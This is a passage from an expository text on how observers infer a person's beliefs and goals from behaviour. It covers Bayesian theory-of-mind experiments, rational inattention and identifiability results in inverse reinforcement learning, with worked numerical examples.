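| tea | had it swapped | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0003 | 0.001 |

Closing the door once gives a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of the person wanting coffee but having mixed up the cupboards. Repeated trips to the left could not distinguish this from the other leading explanation. The probability that the person wants coffee rises from 0.14 to 0.76, and the probability that they mixed up the cupboards rises from 0.10 to 0.51.

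The second choice is informative because all the people in the table have the same belief by then, and only their goals can differ. Once the observer thinks the person wants coffee, a swapped belief explains the first trip better than a slip does. A slip is still possible, so the observer gives a probability of 0.24 to the person being a coffee drinker who knew the layout all along. If the person had taken the tea instead, the observer would have put the probability of wanting tea at 0.99 and that of a swapped belief at 0.01.

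The observer who had watched this person drink coffee for years, and whose odds had stayed even, now favours by 19 to 1 the explanation that the person wanted coffee and held a mistaken belief. The original observer moves from 9 to 1 against that explanation to about 2 to 1 in favour. They still disagree on the odds, but the evidence has moved both of them towards the same explanation.

### Walking past one food truck to look for another

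Baker and colleagues (2017) tested whether people reason this way. In their scenario, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. From the office door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot.

If he goes straight to the Korean truck, an observer can infer little more than that he probably likes Korean food. It may be his favorite, or he may prefer Mexican food but doubt that the Mexican truck is there. The observer can't tell from his path how he ranks the other two trucks or what he thinks is behind the building.

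Suppose instead that he walks past the Korean truck, goes round the building, sees the Lebanese truck and turns back to eat Korean food. He passed the Korean truck, so he must have hoped for something better. He turned back from the Lebanese truck, so he wasn't hoping for that. This leaves the Mexican truck, which is not on campus. People who watched this path judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least, and that he had set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot.

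This conclusion depends on what he finds there. If the far spot is empty and he turns back, he could have been looking for either of the missing trucks, and both the model and the raters rated the two as equally likely. If he finds a truck and stays, he likes it better than the Korean one. When there was a truck in the far spot, raters took his brief pause on coming round the corner as a weak sign that it wasn't the one he wanted.

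Baker and colleagues made 78 of these animations by varying the shape of the building, the starting point, the trucks present and the path. They set aside five in which the student's route made no sense under any combination of belief and desire, because he could have taken a shorter route to see behind the building. Sixteen people rated the student's liking for each truck on a seven-point scale. They also rated how strongly he had believed, before setting out, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. The researchers changed the student's name and colour each time so that raters would not apply what they had learned about one student to the next.

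The model determines what the student could see using an isovist, the region visible from a given point when looking in every direction. The display also showed the isovist to the raters and updated it at each step, so unlike an observer in a real street, they did not have to work out his line of sight.

The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones by correlating each model's predictions with the average ratings across the 73 remaining scenarios.

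| Model | Fit to ratings of desires | Fit to ratings of beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| student's beliefs are always true | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| motion heuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 |

In the second model, the student already knows where every truck is, so he has no reason to look behind the building and the model cannot explain why he went. In the third, there is no penalty for walking further, so a detour is not evidence of a strong desire or a hopeful belief. The motion heuristic predicts the ratings without using mental states. It uses only whether the student moved towards or away from each truck, with ten weights fitted to the ratings themselves.

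The heuristic matched the full model almost exactly on beliefs, so the belief ratings alone do not show that people were reasoning about what the student could see. Baker and colleagues reply that the heuristic's predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each, whereas people's ratings were more graded. The better argument is that the heuristic did worst of all on desires, and only the full model did well on both.

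The model's 0.91 correlation for desires comes largely from predicting the differences between seven broad types of scenario, such as going straight to the near truck, or looking and turning back. Desire ratings hardly varied within each type, and the model did not predict the small differences that remained. Belief ratings did vary with the details of each layout, and the model predicted some of that variation.

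Baker and colleagues had reported a more direct test of line of sight in 2011. They compared their model with a version in which the student learns nothing from looking, so his starting belief never changes. In that version, the correlation with desire ratings fell from 0.90 to 0.61, and with belief ratings from 0.76 to 0.39. It could explain why a student turned back only if he had very implausible beliefs from the start. This is good evidence that raters took account of what the student saw on the way. But it is not independent of the later results, since both papers describe the same number of scenarios and participants and appear to analyse the same ratings.

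The 2011 paper also suggests why beliefs were harder to infer than desires. When a thirsty person reaches for a glass, the movement shows what they want, but no movement shows as clearly what they think is in the glass.

### Working out what someone saw

In a second experiment in the 2017 paper, the observers this time knew the person's goal and had to infer what he had seen. Three food carts, Afghani, Burmese and Colombian, stood one each in the north, west and east halls of a building, but the observers could not see which was where. They knew that the person liked Afghani food best and Colombian least, and would keep looking until he found the best cart that was open. The carts could be arranged in six ways, and the Afghani and Burmese carts could each be open or closed, so there were 24 possible worlds.

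In one scenario the person looks into the north hall, walks on until he can see into the west hall, then comes back and eats in the north hall. The north cart must be open, since he eats there. It can't be Afghani, or he would have stayed the first time. If the west cart were Burmese or Colombian, he would have had reason to check the east hall for the Afghani cart. He didn't, so the west cart must be Afghani and closed. He also settled for the north cart without looking at the east one, so the north cart must be Burmese and the east cart Colombian. Observers overwhelmingly chose this arrangement.

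Across 19 such paths, the model's predictions correlated at 0.91 with the average judgements of 176 people recruited online. The correlation was 0.61 for the motion heuristic, even with 48 fitted weights, and 0.63 for the model with true beliefs. The margins of error on these two were wide (0.10 to 0.83 for the heuristic), so the size of the full model's advantage is uncertain. Some paths remained ambiguous for both people and the model. For example, when the person looked into all three halls and returned to the second, several combinations of open and closed carts could explain the path.

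An observer who knows either a person's goal or what the person perceives can therefore use the person's actions to learn about the other. If the observer knows neither, they can't make the argument about the halls, because a person who returns to the north hall might just like whatever is there.

### Whether children notice the detour

Richardson, Baker and colleagues (2012), in *The Development of Joint Belief-Desire Inferences*, showed a similar scene to children aged three to six and to adults. A cartoon bunny points vaguely at three fruits in a tree, says it wants "that one", and knocks all three down. One lands in front of the bunny and the other two roll behind a wall, where one of them falls off the platform and is lost. In the critical version, the bunny passes the near fruit, looks behind the wall, sees the remaining fruit there, and goes back to the near one. By the same reasoning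 as with the trucks, its favourite must be the missing fruit.

Most three- and four-year-olds said the bunny's favourite was the fruit it ended up with. Five- and six-year-olds were somewhat more likely to name the missing fruit, and adults were more likely still. All age groups did well on two easier versions, in which the bunny either went straight to the near fruit or went behind the wall and stayed there.

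The younger children's answers correlated at 0.90 with a model based only on which fruit the bunny took, and at 0.72 with one that includes the bunny's beliefs. Adults' answers correlated best with the model that includes beliefs, at 0.94, but almost as well, at 0.92, with a model that includes desires and no beliefs. Each correlation is calculated from 18 numbers, and 12 of those come from the two easier versions, where beliefs matter less. The change with age in the critical version is better evidence than the small differences between correlations.

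Richardson and colleagues excluded 28 children who got a memory or control question wrong, so forgetting the film is unlikely to explain the younger children's answers. The researchers suggest three other explanations. Young children may find it hard to infer a belief and a desire together. They may not expect others to take efficient routes, so a detour would not seem to need explaining. Or they may understand the detour but be unable to ignore the fruit the bunny finally took. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

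The numbers in this study's model can also be used to work out how much a detour reveals about belief. The favourite fruit is worth 15 to the bunny and the second favourite 5. If the near fruit is its second favourite, going straight there is worth 5 − 1.5 = 3.5 after the effort of walking. Going behind the wall is worth 15 − 3.25 = 11.75 if the favourite is there, and 5 − 3 = 2 if it isn't and the bunny has to turn back. With p for the chance it gives to the favourite being there, looking is worthwhile when

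p × 11.75 + (1 − p) × 2 > 3.5

which means when p is above about 0.15. The bunny does not have to believe that its favourite is behind the wall. It need only think there is a fair chance. If the favourite were worth 30, a chance of 0.06 would be enough.

Someone who looks and turns back has therefore shown what they were hoping to find, but they may have been unsure it was there rather than mistaken. Harold, too, might have walked to the locked library on a slim chance that it was open. The length of the detour helps the observer a little, because a longer walk takes more desire or more confidence. In the 2011 food-truck study, raters adjusted their judgements according to how far the student had to walk before he could see the far spot.

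### Sentences about a player who opens boxes

The food-truck raters judged beliefs by choosing numbers for three possibilities. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), a hundred people instead watched animations of a puzzle game and rated sentences about the player's beliefs. The player tries to reach one of four gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and the keys may be inside closed boxes. One sentence was "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1."

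In one animation, the player picks up a red key, which only one gem requires. That gem also requires a blue key, yet the player walks straight past box 1. Raters concluded that the player did not believe box 1 contained a blue key. The model's predictions correlated at 0.93 with people's judgements of the goal and at 0.92 with their ratings of the belief sentences.

These correlations are high, but they are not evidence about false beliefs. The model assumed that the player knew where every key was, so only the observer was uncertain. Ying and colleagues describe this as an important limitation.

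Their follow-up, *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, lets the player be ignorant of what is in a box, or wrongly confident about it, until they look inside. One group of participants wrote sentences about what the player believed. Two further groups, of about a hundred people each, rated sentences about either the player's current beliefs or their beliefs at the start. The full model's correlation with the ratings was 0.76, compared with 0.10 for a version in which the player's beliefs are always true.

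Comparing what the player likely believed at the start with what they likely believe after looking inside a box reveals a false belief. When the player walks past two boxes, opens the third and finds it empty, it becomes very unlikely that they still believe there is a key in it. It remains likely that they believed this at the start, because that is why they went there.

An observer can infer how a player ranked the boxes from the order in which the player opens them, but can infer much less about how sure the player was. In one scenario, the player first walks away from box 3, finds box 2 empty, and then heads back towards box 3. Raters became only slightly less confident that the player had originally believed box 3 was empty. The player might have been convinced that it was empty, or might just have thought box 2 was a better bet.

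The model's judgments differed from people's on the word "know". The model counted any true belief as knowledge, so when a player walked past two boxes towards a third, it assigned a fair chance to the player knowing what was in the third box. Raters were more inclined to say that the player did not know, because the player had not yet looked inside. For sentences about what the player knew at the start, the correlation between the model's and raters' judgments was only 0.31, even when the researchers gave the model correct translations of the sentences into its formal language. Raters seem to use perceptual access both as evidence about what someone believes and as a condition for saying that they know it.

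### Agreement with human judges

All these correlations measure how well a model predicts what observers think about a person's mind, not whether the observers are right. The student in the food-truck animations followed a path the researchers laid out, so there was no real belief for the raters to get right or wrong. The researchers also set β, the reliability of the student's choices, to match the raters' judgements.

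Baker and colleagues discuss this gap in their 2017 paper. People walking towards food may well plan efficiently, so observers who assume this may reach correct conclusions. But observers might make the same assumption in situations where people plan poorly. A model could then describe the observers accurately and still be wrong about the people they are watching.

The samples also limit the findings. Sixteen people from one university's participant pool gave all the ratings in the first food-truck experiment. The researchers compared the model with average ratings, so we learn little about how much observers differ.

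In the box experiments, the raters also departed from Bayes' rule. They seemed to rate how strongly the evidence supported a belief sentence rather than how probable the sentence was overall, a difference that would matter to a helper. The model fitted their ratings best when it gave each sentence an even chance of being true before any evidence came in. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.92 with that starting point and 0.86 when the model started from the actual range of possibilities.

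The difference can be large. Someone with a swapped belief about the cupboards goes left and then closes the door with probability 0.4525, averaged over the two drinks, compared with 0.0475 for someone who knows the layout. An observer who starts from even odds would put the chance of a swapped belief at 0.4525 / 0.5, or about 0.9. An observer who takes into account that only one person in ten has a swapped belief would put it at 0.51. A system that copied the first observer's judgements would correct people much too often.

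### Overlooking and forgetting

People can fail to notice things in plain view, so the 2011 food-truck model included a small probability that the student misses something he should be able to see. A probability of 0.1 fitted the ratings best, although the researchers tried only a few values and did not regard it as precise.

Even a chance this small can weaken the evidence considerably. Suppose that a tea drinker who opens the left cupboard overlooks the tea one time in ten, perhaps because it is behind the flour, and then closes the door as readily as a coffee drinker would. The chance that a tea drinker closes the door rises from 0.05 to

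0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14

After seeing the door close, the observer now gives coffee a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.76, and a swapped belief 0.36 instead of 0.51. A closed door is strong evidence only if the observer is fairly sure that the person saw what was inside. Watching the person move the packets around would help the observer be sure of that.

People also forget what they have seen. In the box-searching model, once the player has seen that a box is empty, the probability that it holds a key drops to zero and stays there. That is reasonable for a game that lasts a minute, but it would be a poor assumption about someone who stocked the cupboards a month ago. An observer who relied on it would mistake forgetting for a change in preferences. An observer could also wrongly assume that a person doesn't know a fact they never saw, when someone else may have told them.

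### Choosing what to look at

So far the person has overlooked things by accident. People also decide how closely to look, and economists model this as rational inattention. Information has a cost, and the person gathers only as much as they expect to be worth it. In the standard version, the probability of choosing option j is

P(j) ∝ P⁰(j) × exp(value of j / λ)

Here λ is the utility the person gives up for each unit of information, and P⁰(j) is the probability they would give, before looking, to choosing j. This is softmax choice with β equal to 1/λ, weighted towards the options that seemed good in advance. If λ is high enough, the person does not look at all and takes whatever seemed best.

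In the glass-door example, suppose that tea is worth 1 to someone who is 90% sure, wrongly, that it is in the right-hand cupboard. In this model, looking is worth the effort only if exp(1/λ) is greater than 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so λ must be below about 0.46. If λ is higher, they walk to the right-hand cupboard without looking. Someone who is only 60% sure would look as long as λ is below about 2.5. Glass doors are therefore less likely to correct people who are confidently wrong than people who already had doubts.

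The goal also affects whether someone looks. If tea is worth 2 instead of 1, the person who is 90% sure will look if looking costs up to 0.91. What people perceive therefore depends on what they already believed and how much they care, so line of sight no longer determines their belief independently of their goal. An observer who gives everyone in front of the glass the same small chance of being mistaken will underestimate that chance for people who are already confident and for people who care little about the outcome.

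In *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, Kristensen and Zhu (2026) ask what an observer can still learn from such people's choices. They divide the value of each option into a part the person knows in advance, such as its price, and a part the person has to find out. The observer sees many choices, along with the features that determine both parts and the cost of information, and knows which features determine which.

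If people with the same observed features do not differ in any other way, an observer can separate what a person values from what they believe. When the facts a person has to find out change, their prior beliefs stay the same, so any change in their choices reflects how much they value those facts and how closely they look. After choosing a zero and a unit for the scale of value, the observer can recover both the values and how closely the person looks without knowing the prior beliefs. The observer can then recover the prior beliefs, even if they are mistaken, from how choices shift when the facts the person knows in advance change.

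This last step requires the observer to already know a good deal about how people value the part known in advance, and Kristensen and Zhu describe the result as very weak. The result is consistent with the proof that every belief has a matching goal, because these assumptions exclude the matching goals.

The observer can learn less if people also differ in ways that cannot be seen, as they usually do. The observer can still recover how much people value the facts they have to find out. To recover the value of the part known in advance, Kristensen and Zhu need the prior to be either known or not too far from the truth. They find no way to recover the prior without very strong restrictions, because people's choices reflect both the prior and the hidden differences between them, and the observer knows neither. For example, some of the people who walk past the glass to the wrong cupboard were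 sure they knew where the tea was, while others had doubts but found it too much trouble to look.

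## How the person acts in varied environments

An observer who cannot tell what a person has seen can change the conditions in which the person acts, or wait for them to change, and watch how the person responds. This helps to tell a mistaken belief from a different goal only when the two explanations predict different responses, and for many changes they predict the same one.

### A food stall that may be closed

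Ann and Ben can each eat near home or walk to a distant food stall that may be closed. They go if p × u is greater than c, where p is the probability they assign to the stall being open, u is the extra value of eating there, and c is the effort of the walk. Ann is confident that the stall is open and likes its food a little better (p = 0.9 and u = 5). Ben loves the food but thinks the stall is almost certainly closed (p = 0.09 and u = 50). The stall is open nine days in ten, so Ann is right and Ben is mistaken.

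Ann and Ben both have p × u = 4.5, so both stop going when the cost of the walk, c, exceeds 4.5. An observer could watch them set out from a hundred starting points and learn only this one number. Their slips don't help either, because under softmax choice the probability of going depends only on the advantage of going, p × u − c, which is the same for both of them at every value of c.

Other changes move the most that each would pay in effort to get there:

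| Change | Ann's limit | Ben's limit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| the food is worth twice as much to them | 9 | 9 |
| a bonus of 10 for making the trip, open or closed | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| a bonus of 10 only if the stall is open | 13.5 | 5.4 |
| a bonus of 10 only if the stall is closed | 5.5 | 13.6 |
| a flag, visible from home, shows that the stall is open | 5 | 50 |

The bonus for an open stall distinguishes Ann from Ben because each expects to receive it with a different probability, p. It raises the limit from p × u to p × (u + 10), so the limit rises by p for each unit of bonus. That rise is (13.5 − 4.5) / 10 = 0.9 for Ann and (5.4 − 4.5) / 10 = 0.09 for Ben. Dividing 4.5, the limit without the bonus, by p then gives u. The flag makes both of them certain that the stall is open, so the limit becomes u, and dividing 4.5 by u gives p.

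Varying the cost alone cannot separate Ann and Ben, but the observer still has to choose a cost at which to offer the bonus. With β = 1 and a cost of 4.5, Ann goes almost every time and Ben goes 71% of the time, so a trip favours Ann's explanation by only 1.4 to 1. At a cost of 9, which lies between their limits, Ann goes 99% of the time and Ben less than 3%. A single trip then favours Ann's explanation by 37 to 1, and a day at home favours Ben's by 89 to 1.

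The observer can infer p from the bonus only if the bonus is worth the same to Ben whether the stall is open or closed. This is the problem of state-dependent utility again. If 10 is worth twice as much to Ben when the stall is open, the observer will estimate his p as 0.18 instead of 0.09. The offer must also not change his belief. Ben might reason that nobody would promise a bonus unless the stall were likely to open. If this raises his p from 0.09 to 0.225, his new limit is 0.225 × 60 = 13.5, the same as Ann's, and the observer will wrongly conclude that he was confident all along.

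### Recovering the goal when the beliefs are known

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour, and several of its theorems concern what an observer can learn by watching in more than one environment. For example, suppose that boarding a bus to the market is worth r + q × m to a passenger, where r is her enjoyment of the ride, q is the chance that the bus gets there, and m is the value of reaching the market. When the bus always gets there, an observer can infer from her choices that boarding is worth 2 to her, but not how much of that value comes from the ride and how much from reaching the market. Then the bus starts breaking down on half its trips, and the value of boarding falls to 1.5. The equations r + m = 2 and r + 0.5 × m = 1.5 have one solution, r = 1 and m = 1.

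Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version. They assume softmax choice, with β and the discount γ known, and a person who knows how each environment works. In a single environment the reward must have the form

r(s, a) = (1/β) × log P(a | s) + V(s) − γ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

where P(a | s) is how often the person takes action a in state s. Any set of values V gives a reward that fits, so one number per state remains free. Now let someone with the same rewards act in a second environment. A formula of the same form, with different transition probabilities and different values, must give the same r. Setting the two formulas equal for every action in every state produces linear equations in the two sets of values. With three states and two actions there are six equations for six unknown values.

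These equations can never determine the values or the reward completely, because adding a constant to the reward does not change behaviour. Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equations determine at least one of the two sets of values up to a constant. The observer can then work out the reward up to a constant too. If the same condition holds, the observer can also do this by watching two people with the same rewards but different discounts, instead of one person in two environments. Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that an observer can learn both the discounts and the rewards by watching experts with different planning horizons.

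The condition is hard to check as Cao and colleagues state it. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent condition that a computer can check easily. The observer puts the coefficients of the equations into a matrix and calculates its rank, which is the number of independent equations. For n states, the rank must be 2n − 1.

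One of their tests used a grid of 100 squares in which a simulated agent could move up, down, left or right. A random neighbouring square replaced the intended one with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The condition held, and they recovered the reward for each move in each square up to a constant. The condition also held when they kept the environment the same and varied the discount.

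An observer who has to estimate choice probabilities from a limited record needs more than this, because two similar environments can pass the test and still lead to poor estimates. If the bus's reliability falls from 100% to 95%, m is the fall in the value of boarding divided by 0.05. An error of 0.05 in measuring that fall changes the estimate of m by 1, which is as large as m itself.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier studied a person who never slips and whose rewards depend only on the state they are in. The observer can learn from such a person's choices which option they prefer but not by how much, and so can recover the reward only up to a constant and a choice of units. If the person chooses by softmax instead, the observer can also recover the units, because a person who cares more slips less. Amin and Singh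 also exclude someone who is indifferent to everything, since that person might behave in any way.

They show that an observer who can build any environment, and who sees what the person would do in every state, needs very few environments to work out how much the person values each state. The observer first pairs off the states and lets the person either stay in one or move to the other. Each round of choices eliminates half the remaining candidates for best state, and the same procedure finds the worst. For every other state, the observer then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. The observer adjusts the odds until the person would switch, and those odds give the state's value, much as Ramsey used a coin toss to divide his scale. The observer can run these gambles for all the states at once. With 100 states and a tolerance of 0.01 on a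 scale from 0 to 1, it takes about 7 environments each to find the best state, find the worst and run the gambles.

These gambles work only if the person believes the stated odds. Someone who distrusts them, and treats a stated 80% chance of the best state as an even chance, will give up a state worth 0.5 only for a stated chance of at least 80%, so the observer will record that state as worth 0.8.

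Some parts of a goal stay hidden in every environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer cannot fully recover the reward, however many people the observer watches, if the state includes something that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. A person may enjoy sunny days, but their choices can't reveal this because no action brings sunny days about. A helper can usually ignore a preference of this kind, since the helper can't act to satisfy it either.

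The observer can sometimes recover more by assuming limits on what the person might want. Rolland and colleagues tested a model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls on its own. The model had 400 states, and recovering the reward without such limits required a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, existing capital and new investment), the observer could recover the weights exactly.

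### When the person has not noticed the change

All of these theorems for recovering goals assume that the observer knows what the person believes about each environment, usually because the person is right about it. If the passenger has not heard about the breakdowns, she boards as often as before, and boarding still appears to be worth 2. An observer who assumes she knows about them will solve r + m = 2 and r + 0.5 × m = 2, get r = 2 and m = 0, and conclude that she values riding the bus but places no value on the market.

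Another environment will sometimes expose the error. Suppose the road to the market closes, so the bus only drives round the town, and the passenger reads about this in the newspaper. The value she places on boarding falls to 1. The observer now has values of 2, 2 and 1 for a bus that gets there always, half the time and never. No r and m fit all three, because each fall of 0.5 in reliability should lower the value by the same amount. The theorem by Cao and colleagues allows for this case, in which no single reward explains the behaviour. The observer then knows that some assumption is wrong, but it could be the one about her beliefs or the one that her goal stayed the same. If she also misses the news about the road, the values are 2, 2 and 2, and the observer can explain all three by a love of buses.

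Treating the person's beliefs as unknown in every environment leaves the observer worse off with each new one. With three states and two actions, a new environment supplies 3 more numbers from behaviour, but it also adds 12 unknowns if the person's beliefs about it can be anything. The bonus at the food stall avoids this problem because it changes something that Ann and Ben both know about and does not change p, which the observer does not know. The observer then has two measurements and still only two unknowns.

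Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person in an environment that changes over time, as economies do, instead of different people in different places. They require that the person adapt to the changes. This is demanding in practice because people often take a while to notice that prices, timetables or shop hours have changed. Until they do, the observer will misread their goals in the way just described.

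### Acting without a single answer

When several explanations remain, most methods pick one and proceed as if it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead keep every reward that fits the evidence, which they call the feasible set. Each further piece of evidence, such as a demonstration or a comparison between two courses of action, rules out some of these rewards. The observer then chooses the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the rewards that remain. The larger that loss, the less informative the evidence is for the task.

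The same calculation works for beliefs and goals together. Suppose an observer knows that someone is like either Ann or Ben, and has to predict their limit when there is a bonus of 10 for an open stall. The safest guess is 9.45, which will be wrong by 4.05 in either case. If the observer instead has to predict their limit when the food is worth twice as much to them, the guess is 9, with no error in either case. Whether the evidence is enough therefore depends on what the observer has to predict. The guess of 9.45 is also not the limit of either candidate. Lazzati and Metelli similarly find that the safest reward to report need not be in the feasible set.

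Rolland and colleagues give an exact condition for predicting behaviour in a new environment without knowing the reward. Every reward that fits the old environments predicts correctly in the new one if observing the person there would reveal nothing more about the reward. In a version of their grid with wind that pushes the agent, observing four agents under different wind patterns was enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern, even though the reward remained uncertain. The investment model also met this condition for a third, much more volatile environment. Rawat and Rust report further work, up to 2026, on predictions that stay the same across all rewards that fit.

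As in the kitchen, a helper needs more than a prediction of what the person will do. Knowing for certain that the stall is open would raise the value of the trip from 4.5 to 5 for Ann and from 4.5 to 50 for Ben. A helper who doesn't know whether the person is Ann or Ben can't tell whether this news would be trivial or very welcome.

### Known goals and unknown beliefs

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) treat the person's goal as known and infer the belief. They consider people who know what they want a machine, such as a robotic arm, to do but are wrong about what its unfamiliar controls will do. They watch a person attempt several tasks with known rewards and look for one belief about the controls that explains the person's actions in all of them.

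Their algorithm starts with a guess at the belief, which is a probability for each place an action might lead. The equation for Q uses this belief and the reward for a task to determine the value of every action, and softmax choice turns the values into probabilities. The algorithm then adjusts the belief to make the person's actual actions as probable as possible. In practice, it adjusts the values and the belief together, with a penalty for any mismatch between them. Each task has its own values, but all tasks share one belief.

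An observer cannot work out a person's beliefs from a single task. If the person is always trying to reach the same square, the observer can explain any button they press by supposing they think every button leads straight there. A second target rules out this explanation, because the same button pressed in the same place cannot lead straight to both. More tasks help here, when more environments did not, because the 12 unknown beliefs stay the same from task to task, while each task with a known reward supplies 3 more numbers. The observer therefore needs at least four tasks, and more if some repeat the same information.

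Reddy and colleagues also tried assuming that people's beliefs are not too far from the truth. Under this assumption, a person can expect an action to lead only to places that one of the available actions could actually reach from where they are. For example, they may mix up the buttons, but they do not expect to jump across the grid.

The researchers tested both remedies on simulated people to whom they had assigned beliefs. On a grid of 49 squares, one simulated person mixed up the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, and another mixed them up differently from place to place. The algorithm recovered the beliefs more accurately when there were more targets and when the mix-up was the same everywhere. Restricting beliefs to reachable places could help when the mix-up was the same everywhere, but had mixed effects when it varied. In another simulation, the person steered a moving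 point as though it had no inertia, and overshot the target or circled it. The algorithm correctly inferred that this person thought the arrow keys set the point's speed, when they actually set its acceleration.

Reddy and colleagues then used the inferred beliefs to work out unknown goals. A standard method, which assumed that the simulated person knew what the buttons did, inferred the wrong rewards. The same method inferred accurate rewards when given the scrambled beliefs that the algorithm had learned from tasks with known goals. A third method, which tried to learn the rewards and beliefs together, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. They note that Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis supports this result. They also say that their algorithm can in principle work with unknown rewards, but that not knowing the rewards usually makes the correct beliefs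 too difficult to learn.

The approach therefore depends on some tasks where the goal is clear. An observer can often arrange this, for example by asking someone to move a cursor to a marked spot before watching them do something of their own choosing. The approach also requires the person's belief to stay the same across both sets of tasks. Reddy and colleagues assume this, and consider it reasonable for people who have had some practice with a system but still find it hard to control.

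A test with real people used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Twelve people played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it. The nine possible landing sites gave the algorithm nine tasks with a known goal. Without help, people played as if they underestimated gravity, and often crashed. The belief that best explained their actions was that the game ran more slowly than it did.

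The computer used this belief to work out where the player expected a button to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully far more often and crashed far less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

The help clearly worked, but the evidence that the players had a false belief is weaker. A player who knows exactly how the craft falls but reacts too slowly may also fly as if there were more time. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people know the real physics but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too hard to compute. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which would benefit a slow player whatever they believed. Without help, players on average agreed slightly that they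 understood the game's physics intuitively (4.58 out of 7). The researchers could compare the inferred belief with the true one in simulations, but not with people.

The algorithm also had little to infer. Reddy and colleagues first had it choose among 100 random settings of seven physical quantities, then focused on game speed because it mattered much more than the others. They say that inferring beliefs with many more parts would need better ways of ruling out rival explanations.

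Later studies have also used known goals to investigate beliefs. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, the study of serves mentioned earlier, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) calculated the best direction for each serve. Most elite servers would have won significantly more often by following these calculations. If a server wants only to win, the difference between their choices and the best ones is evidence of a mistaken belief, though it could also result from a limit on how well they plan, as with the Lunar Lander players.

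Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can predict about an AI system when its goal is known and it is right about the effects of its actions in its present environment. They describe a medical system that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how patients do on each, including how the results vary with blood pressure. The hospital then wants to use it for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The observer cannot tell which treatment the system will choose, because two models of the disease agree about every patient it has treated so far but differ about the new ones. In one model, the first treatment works for 20% of the new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%.

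The system would have behaved identically up to now with either model. From that behavior, the observer can narrow the system's estimate of the second treatment's advantage from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. But this range includes values on both sides of zero, so the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues prove when an observer can rule out a choice. Roughly, this is easier if the conditions in the new environment were already common in the old one. If most of the earlier patients had already had the blood pressure that the drug produces, the observer could learn more from the system's record with them about what it would choose for the new patients.

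### Environments chosen to be revealing

The theorem by Amin and Singh applies to an experimenter who can change the environment at will, which few observers can do. Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who can only choose from a fixed list of environments, such as mazes with walls in different places. In one of their examples, an agent always takes a shortest path to a square x. Some of these paths pass through another square, y, which the agent may or may not like passing through. Moving the walls reveals that it does. In another maze, the agent chooses y over x when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which lets the experimenter learn how the two rewards compare.

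Amin and Singh choose the next maze from the list by finding the one in which even the agent's least informative behavior would rule out the most rewards. They prove that choosing mazes one at a time in this way needs only slightly more mazes than the best possible plan. In a simulation on a grid of 100 squares, one square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Using a single maze, the best of more than a thousand attempts still misjudged the value of some square by more than 5. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) continues this work on choosing environments.

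Researchers in planning study a related problem called goal recognition design. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design* defines the task as choosing, from a set of permitted changes to an environment, those that minimise the maximum number of steps someone can take before their goal becomes clear. For example, if the routes to two shops share the first hundred metres of a street, a fence down the middle could make people choose a side at the start. Keren and Yeoh's (2019) tutorial, *Goal Recognition Design*, lists smart homes, online shopping and robots that work with people among the possible uses.

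Most of this work assumes that the person knows the environment, so it helps an observer tell one goal from another, but not a different goal from a mistaken belief. Keren, Xu and colleagues (2020) drop this assumption in *Information Shaping for Enhanced Goal Recognition of Partially-Informed Agents*, where the observer knows the whole environment but the person knows only part of it. Before the person sets out, the observer can tell them some of the missing facts, chosen so that their actions will reveal their goal as early as possible.

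Keren and colleagues point out that giving a person more information does not always make their goal easier to recognise. Suppose the tea and the coffee are both in the left cupboard, but a visitor believes the coffee is on the right. The visitor goes left for tea and right for coffee, so an observer can tell the goal from the first step. Once someone corrects the mistake, the visitor goes left for either drink. A false belief can therefore help an observer identify the goal, provided the observer knows about the belief.

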